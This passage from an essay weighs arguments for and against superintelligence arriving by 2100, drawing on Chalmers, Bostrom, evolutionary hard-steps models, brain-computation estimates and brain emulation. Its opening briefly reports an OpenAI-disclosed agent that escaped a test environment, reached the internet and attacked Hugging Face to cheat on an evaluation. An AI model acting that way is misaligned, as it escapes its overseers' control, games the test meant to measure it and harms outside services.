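All these calculations depend on people being able to tell whether superintelligence has arrived. On 25 July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

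The replies to Altman used several standards. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group said that escaping human control would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. In this case, the models were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

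Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, used two criteria for the singularity that they traced to Vinge: the machine must repeatedly improve itself, and it must exceed human intelligence. They thought that OpenAI's systems met neither. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people must start a new training run to get a smarter one. On the second criterion, they wrote that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do.

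The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, drawing on American coverage, described the evidence that a classic singularity would produce. AI would do a growing share of the research, its gains would carry over from one field to another, and each generation would help build a much stronger one in less time. No benchmark shows this happening. The site also pointed out that Altman runs a company that sells the systems he was judging, which raises his burden of proof but doesn't make him wrong. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

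Most of these standards concern independence or self-improvement, and the choice between H1 and H2 depends on neither. A machine that had no goals of its own and never changed its own weights could still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns only performance. The definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either, since people can compare performance one field at a time. But the very easy tasks that AI still fails count against the claim that superintelligence has arrived if they require thinking.

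A fair test of superintelligence would fix the tasks in advance, because otherwise enthusiasts can count every new ability as superintelligence and sceptics can keep raising the standard. The tasks should come from many fields, and some should take months or require the machine to learn an unfamiliar job. The machine should have to beat the best specialists, working without its help, by a wide margin, as chess programs beat the world champion. Narrow success would not be enough to pass. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems, but all of them were in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The phrase "virtually all areas of thought" in Bostrom's definition is still vague, so people could reasonably disagree about a machine that wins in nine fields out of ten.

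### Acting before anyone knows

In the 2017 Facebook argument, somebody asked Dubhashi whether H2 might be improbable but still likely enough to deserve attention, because human survival could be at stake. He answered sarcastically that he also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had given strong arguments for the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and that nobody had done anything similar for AI.

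He was referring to Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. The collider could make microscopic black holes only if space has extra dimensions of a particular kind, and any that formed should evaporate almost instantly. Giddings and Mangano assumed that they would be stable and calculated how fast one could swallow the Earth. The speed depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the familiar way. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the solar system would reach the end of its natural life first.

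If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the survival of old white dwarfs, the very dense remnants of dead stars, rules out the danger. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, would have created the same kind of black holes on white dwarfs and so destroyed them long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous distance remains. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star, and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

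There is no comparable evidence for H1. Collisions like those in the collider have happened naturally on stars for billions of years, but there is no record of civilizations that tried to build superintelligence and failed.

Even an excellent safety argument supports only limited confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation like this gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

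P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found such a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived even if such disasters were common in the universe.

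The same correction applies to anyone who is nearly certain of H1. If a critic's argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of H2, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 20 percent chance of H2 if it is, the probability of H2 is about 2 percent. Anyone who is nearly certain of H2 has to lower their confidence for the same reason.

Dubhashi objected that people shouldn't have to compute the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other things more pressing. If any tiny probability of disaster demanded action, people could never safely do anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't help when a disaster has a known mechanism and a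 probability of one in a trillion. With enough lives at stake, even that risk could outweigh every ordinary concern, though many people would rather ignore such small probabilities. A 2 percent probability is far larger, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

It is harder to say how much people should do about H2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that preparing for the dangers of extraordinarily capable AI probably takes more lead time than dealing with those of existing systems, and that people lose little by starting early if the problem turns out to be easy. An essay in Noema argues instead that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical, and that the public would do better to discuss real problems than hypothetical ones.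 This objection is stronger against plans that require large sacrifices. A 2 percent chance of H2 is enough to justify paying a few hundred researchers to work out how people could control a superintelligence, but a moratorium that deprives people of useful AI for decades would need much better evidence.

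## The case that superintelligence is achievable by 2100

People argued for H2 long before today's AI systems existed, and most of their case does not depend on how well those systems work. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out as a series of premises in *The Singularity* (2010), so that opponents could see what they had to deny.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. What he called AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

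1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.

Each premise holds "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. This condition serves roughly the same purpose as "unhampered" in H2. Chalmers excluded some obstacles from the definition, because counting every possible one would make the conclusion almost trivially true.

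The argument does not establish H2, because Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. His own forecast is more relevant. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If human-level AI came in 2095, there might be too little time left for the other two steps. On the other hand, H2 requires less than AI++, because a machine could greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all areas of thought without being as far beyond them as they are beyond mice.

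Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise, one from evolution and one from the brain. The second is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a working emulation would be AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied this because they think human minds can do things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that if the brain relies on some unusual physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use the same process. The philosopher John Searle has argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind, but H2 is about performance, and a machine without a mind could still do better science than any human. These replies show only that emulation is possible, which Häggström's critics had already granted, not that anyone will manage it by 2100.

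The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is only more like the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are much more promising, because developers can nearly always improve a program or train it for longer. To reject the second premise, someone would have to believe that progress stops at about the human level, either because nothing can be much more intelligent or because people cannot design anything that is, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were there.

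The third premise relies on the claim that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing intelligent machines, which Chalmers thought was the most promising claim for opponents to challenge. But there are reasons to expect machines to far exceed human intelligence even if they never design a successor.

### What machines have that brains lack

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several physical advantages that computers have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles per second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 120 metres per second, but they travel between computers at close to the speed of light. The skull also limits the size of a brain, while a computer can be as large as a warehouse.

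Software has other advantages over brains. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a doctor, but a program that could do a doctor's job could be copied onto thousands of computers within a day. Developers can edit a program, see whether it improves and undo the change if it doesn't, which nobody can do with a brain. Programs can also have far larger working memories than people, who can hold only a few items in mind at once. And programs can copy what they have learned directly to each other, while people have to teach it.

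The advantage is smaller than the raw speeds suggest. A brain makes up for its slow neurons by using about 86 billion of them at once, and a program that needed a whole data centre to match one person might think no faster than that person. Speed also helps less when a researcher has to wait for an experiment. Still, if a program equalled the best mathematician and ran 100 times as fast, it could do a century of that mathematician's work in a year. Bostrom's list therefore makes superintelligence likely soon after human-level AI, provided the first systems are as good as leading specialists and cheap to run, but it is no reason to think that anyone will reach human-level AI.

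### The argument from evolution

The usual reason for expecting human-level AI is that nature has already produced human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, because birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly before people built aircraft. Engineers have goals and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did.

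Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument from evolution in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and found two versions of it. In one version, the success of evolution's blind search shows that designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so human engineers will probably find one. This requires some confidence in engineers that must be justified separately, and anyone who is confident enough in them doesn't need the argument from evolution.

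In the other version, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Including other animals raises the total to about 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would also have to run a billion times faster than real time.

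Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the inputs they listed seem to give a minimum of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would multiply their power by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹.

Engineers could take many shortcuts. Much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody could say which. The project looks feasible this century if the saving is 25 orders of magnitude, but hopeless if it is 5. This leaves the more general argument that intelligence cannot be too hard to design if evolution produced it.

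### Why human existence may prove little

Both versions assume that it was not extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution's success on Earth may not show this. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, and that the universe is large enough for this to happen somewhere. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers exist.

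How much people can learn from their own existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who knows all this wakes up in one of the rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, this person should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Before they see the room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the number is 7, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of heads, because everyone has a number up to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent do if it landed tails.

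Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also take their own existence as evidence that many people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing the number 7 then brings the odds back to even.

The two rules lead to different conclusions about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under self-sampling, the likelihood ratio is 1, so our existence is not evidence either way, because all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however hard that was. Under self-indication, our existence multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, relative to the hypothesis that it evolves with probability one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many more observers. Even if all the other evidence favoured the harder hypothesis by a trillion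 trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should be almost certain that intelligence evolves easily.

That is a good reason to distrust self-indication here. The rule also requires anyone who starts with a nonzero probability that the world contains infinitely many observers like them to become certain that it does. It does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers who, like humans, see no sign of aliens and live on a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to arrive. Shulman and Bostrom left the choice of rule open, and philosophers have not settled it, so the best evidence is whatever holds up under self-sampling, the less favourable rule.

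### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not on other branches of the family tree. Clever animals on those branches are therefore much better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems of their own, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number.

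Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the steps from a simple nervous system to intelligence like a crow's were probably not very hard. This removes one of the ways in which human intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that no step was hard and 20 percent to each of three candidates for the single hard step: the first nervous system, the development from there to a crow's intelligence, and the development from a crow's intelligence to a human's. If the evidence from animals rules out the second candidate and is equally likely under the other possibilities, the chance that no step was hard rises from 40 to 50 percent.

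In a set of slides, Shulman named the three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from animals to humans may have been hard, or the common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on. Such luck could stay hidden. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use proteins that the common ancestor already had.

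The last step to human-level intelligence could have been easy even though it has happened only once. Humans have taken over the niche for clever toolmakers and helped to wipe out other species, perhaps including their closest relatives. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, observers will usually find themselves alone even if the step is easy.

### Were there any hard steps?

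The time evolution took is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that humans exist because of one or two extremely improbable "hard steps".

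The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with locks. Imagine a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and suppose that we hear only about the people who succeed. In the successful cases, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have taken about 15 or 20 minutes. The times therefore do not show how hard the hardest locks were, but they do limit how many there could have been. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth is habitable for T years and intelligence evolves at some point in that period, the chance that it appears by time t is:

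(t/T)ⁿ

Estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable have shortened since 1983. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that about 1.1 billion habitable years remain out of 5.5 billion, which means humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of completing them all that early is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. With twenty steps it is about 1 percent, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. The model also makes more than one hard step very unlikely in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. This supports H2, because AI designers have to reproduce what brains do but can ignore most of the rest of biology. However, even a single step could have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

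Biologists and Earth scientists have since questioned whether there were any hard steps at all. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. People consider these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first species to take a step may have occupied the niche or changed the environment so that no other species could follow. They also suggest that other species may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. (*Science Advances* published the paper on 14 February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*.)

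An amoeba called *Paulinella* makes the second explanation more plausible. Biologists had long thought that complex cells acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, only once, more than a billion years ago. But *Paulinella* independently acquired the ancestors of similar structures about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know about them.

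Mills and colleagues also explained why humans came so late. People need at least 53 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach this level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. Carter had treated the Earth as habitable throughout that time, so the coincidence he noticed may have nothing to do with improbable steps.

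If this is right, evolution took four billion years partly because it had to wait for oxygen, a delay engineers don't face. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose to test it by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets, at least the earlier steps were probably not hard.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a version of the older view. They argue that evolution had two especially hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something that can interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two had to develop together. But even if both steps were as hard as Prokopenko and colleagues suspect, engineers do not have to repeat them. The genetic code is irrelevant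 to AI because engineers do not build computers out of cells. Language would be a more serious obstacle if machines had to invent it, but they can learn the languages people already have.

The argument from evolution moderately supports H2. It makes many possible obstacles less likely, especially those in the development of animal brains, but it can't rule out that evolution depended on one very lucky step near the beginning or the end. It also provides little evidence about dates, since engineers might need 300 years to do what took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

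### How much computing a brain does

The human brain also shows roughly how much computing power is enough for human-level intelligence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this amount. The method he trusted most estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

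Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. A brain uses about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which supports an upper limit of about the size Carlsmith gave. Kurzweil's estimate for all of humanity is about 10¹⁶ operations per second for each person, which is within Carlsmith's main range.

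In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith is right, some computers were already powerful enough to run a human-level mind. Vinge's worry that computers might be ten billion times too weak would have been a good argument for H1, but it now looks much less plausible.

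But human-level AI needs more than computing power. Somebody has to find the right software, and Carlsmith did not estimate how hard that would be. The computer also needs enough memory and has to move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition program needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹ to learn how, a billion times as many. Carlsmith also warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of these numbers, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low ones.

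### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would partly avoid the software problem, because people could copy a design that already works without fully understanding it. An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside the brain as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

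To emulate a brain, researchers need to record the activity of its neurons while it is alive, map its wiring after death, and combine both kinds of data in a computer model connected to a real or virtual body. To map the wiring, they cut the brain into extremely thin slices, photograph these with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the AI's tracing mistakes.

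Mapping has made the most visible progress. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* that Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their partners had mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map includes all 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). It has more than 300 million connections and took about four years to make (The New Indian Express, *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*).

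In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, cites this estimate in *Building Brains on a Computer* but thinks that about five years and $100 million could now be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, mark neurons in different colours, and leave much of the proofreading to AI. So far they have mapped only parts of the mouse brain, including a piece of the visual cortex that the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes.

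Models of whole brains are much less advanced than the maps. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in a real fly about to feed. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, which then showed several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on the 2024 work and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years.

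A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the wiring of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans since 1986, but there is still no complete emulation. Schons blames a lack of data. The wiring shows which neurons are connected, but not exactly how each one responds, and the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. Nobody yet knows which other details matter, such as hormones or the cells that surround neurons. This is a serious problem for larger animals, because researchers may never be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain, in which case they would have to infer much of its activity from its structure.

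Mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, more than any government would pay. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, but they estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron too few connections. Even with these simplifications, the simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain.

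Seventy-four years is a long time for a field that went from mapping a worm's nervous system to mapping a fly's brain in four decades with very few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They think insect emulations are possible within a decade, and Schons expects a human one "likely in the next few decades". Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave it a 50 percent chance by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). These are guesses by enthusiasts, and nobody has yet emulated even a worm. Still, the remaining problems look like missing data and high costs rather than something impossible.

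To get from an emulated person to superintelligence, people would have to use the advantages Bostrom attributes to machines. They could run many copies of the best scientists at high speed, or experiment with changes to the copies. Running them that fast would require much better computers, since the Fudan simulation would have to be 120 times faster just to match the speed of a human brain.

### Several routes to one goal

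H2 needs only one route to succeed. Besides machine learning and emulation, Chalmers mentioned artificial evolution and the enhancement of human brains by genetic changes, drugs or implants. (Enhanced people count only if "superintelligence" covers any mind, and Chalmers suspected that living tissue would always limit their speed.) If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

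P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Suppose that by 2100, without bans or disasters, machine learning has a 40 percent chance of producing superintelligence, emulation 20 percent, brain enhancement 10 percent and artificial evolution 5 percent. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 41 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds, and so the probability of H2, is about 59 percent, even though each route is more likely to fail than to succeed.

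The calculation is too optimistic if the routes can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an obstacle that blocks all of them. To keep each route's overall chance the same, we have to double its chance of success in the case where the obstacle does not exist:

| Route | Overall chance | Chance if there is no common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 40% | 80% |
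| Brain emulation | 20% | 40% |
| Brain enhancement | 10% | 20% |
| Artificial evolution | 5% | 10% |
| At least one, if independent | 59% | – |
| At least one, with the common obstacle | 46% | 91% |

The other three routes now add only 6 percentage points to the 40 percent for machine learning. They are also much less useful as a backup if machine learning turns out not to work. If the routes were independent, there would still be a 32 percent chance that at least one of the other three succeeds. With a possible common obstacle, the failure of machine learning would be evidence that the obstacle exists, raising its probability from 50 to 83 percent and leaving only about a 9 percent chance that another route succeeds.

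The overlap between the routes is therefore as important as their number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that brain emulation has different technical bottlenecks from deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI, so a slowdown in one need not affect the other equally. For example, a failure to find good learning algorithms would not stop researchers from slicing brains to map them. But these researchers already rely on AI to trace neurons, and every route except brain enhancement needs a great deal of computing power.

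All four routes would also fail if intelligence had a limit not far above the best human minds. There is no natural example of a superintelligence, so the argument from evolution doesn't support the last step, from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. The case for that step rests mainly on speed, copying and the other advantages of machines.

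## The case that superintelligence is out of reach by 2100

Many people who think superintelligence is out of reach by 2100 accept that it is possible in principle, but believe that researchers still lack the necessary ideas and won't find them in time. A smaller group thinks that greater-than-human intelligence is a confused idea, or that mathematics rules it out.

### A missing idea

In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin argued against Kurzweil's inference that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. They expected the laws of physics to end Moore's law eventually. But they saw no reason for intelligence to improve at the same rate as chips even if chips kept improving, because somebody also has to discover how to use them. They granted that graphics processors and large data sets had greatly improved speech and image recognition. However, those programs were narrow, needed labelled examples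 when most of the world's data has no labels, and did not improve their own ability to learn.

The best-known systems of the time were just as narrow. Deep Blue played chess, IBM's Watson beat the champions of *Jeopardy!*, and a self-driving car won an American government competition in 2007, but none of them could do what the others did. Connecting such programs to a switch that sends each task to the right one would not have produced a general intelligence, because people often combine several kinds of thinking in a single task.

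Dubhashi and Lappin called superintelligence a "mere logical possibility". The idea that superintelligent machines will exist isn't contradictory, but the same is true of countless other dangers. Scientists understand climate change well enough to calculate the risk, but they had no mechanism to study for superintelligence because nobody knew which design would work. Dubhashi and Lappin didn't think that copying the brain would solve this problem. Many leading neuroscientists had revolted against the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme, because they doubted its basic assumptions.

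The physicist David Deutsch made a similar argument in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He had no doubt that a program could think as people do, because a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought researchers lacked a theory of creativity, by which he meant the ability to invent new explanations. He thought AI research had made no progress on this in six decades, and that faster computers wouldn't help. He allowed that a single idea might be enough, but said it would have to be one of the best anybody has ever had.

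Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2022 that intelligent systems need a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets them predict the results of actions. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) interprets this as a claim that language models cannot learn a world model from text alone. The claim is probably not about what neural networks can represent, because a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. If LeCun is right, developers will need other kinds of data or another design, such as the one he proposed. His argument therefore counts against one method, not against H2.

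New ideas may also come slowly. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on what he called the "complexity brake", the idea that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system such as the mind, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. Engineers can train a neural network without understanding how the trained network works, just as evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them, but the brake would matter a great deal if they had to understand thinking before they could build a machine that thinks.

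All these arguments depend on an estimate of how long the missing ideas will take. If researchers need one more idea, which could come at any time after an average wait of 50 years, the chance that it comes within 74 years is 1 − e^(−74/50), or about 77 percent. If they need three such ideas, one after another, the chance of finding them all in time is about 19 percent. So someone who thinks a single idea is missing should probably lean towards H2, unless they expect an extremely long wait. The case for H1 is stronger if its supporters can name several deep problems that people must solve in sequence. Even then, the waits are uncertain. Two of the gaps that Dubhashi and Lappin named, learning from unlabelled data and handling more than one narrow task, have already narrowed a great deal.

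### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks the whole debate relies on a false picture of intelligence, found in charts that place animals, geniuses and future machines along one line. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because they are good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that future machines will be different from people rather than above them.

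Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, since people can compare performance field by field. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, people can tell who did better without deciding how many centimetres in the long jump are worth a second in the 1,500 metres. They need a common scale only when each athlete wins some events.

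Kelly also doubts that one machine could be the best at everything. Engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so he expects a mind that does many things to do each of them worse than a specialist. He points out that 200 years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although different machines can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely.

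This is a better argument for H1, but the trade-off applies to systems with fixed resources. A general machine would have to beat human specialists, and it could use far more computing power than a brain does. A data centre could even hold a separate program for each field, provided the programs worked together as well as one person's abilities do. Hardly anybody has tried to build a physical machine that does every job, because separate machines are cheaper. If the same is true of thinking, people might never build a superintelligence that was well within their reach, and H2 would be true.

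François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a mathematical argument against general intelligence in 2017. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method of solving problems does better than any other on average over all possible problems. Every intelligence, including ours, must therefore suit particular kinds of problems. The theorems are correct, but nearly all possible problems are pure noise, with no pattern to find, while the universe people live in is full of patterns. A machine could therefore be better than people at every problem people care about without being better at predicting noise.

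Kelly also asks why anyone assumes that the limit of intelligence is far above us. He writes that every other physical quantity seems to be finite, so intelligence probably is too, and humans might already be at the maximum. They weren't in chess, since programs now beat the world champion easily. A field can still have a ceiling, however. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, notes that programmers have completely solved checkers, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. If medicine or physics had a ceiling just above today's best specialists, no machine could greatly exceed them. But specialists in both fields make many mistakes and disagree about much, which suggests that they are far below any such ceiling.

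Kelly also argues that a universal computer can run any program only if it has unlimited time and memory, which real computers lack. He therefore expects that only something very like human tissue could think like a human at a useful speed. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power count against this, since some computers have probably passed that level already. A superintelligence also doesn't have to think like a human, and Kelly himself considers the strangeness of machine thinking its greatest advantage.

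### Gödel's theorem

Lucas, and later Penrose, based their case against thinking machines on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, they would prove something false. Consistent rules therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

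Lucas applied this to machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so there must be a statement of this kind that it cannot prove, but a person who studies the rules can see that the statement is true. The person can therefore do something the computer can't, and the same reasoning applies to every other computer.

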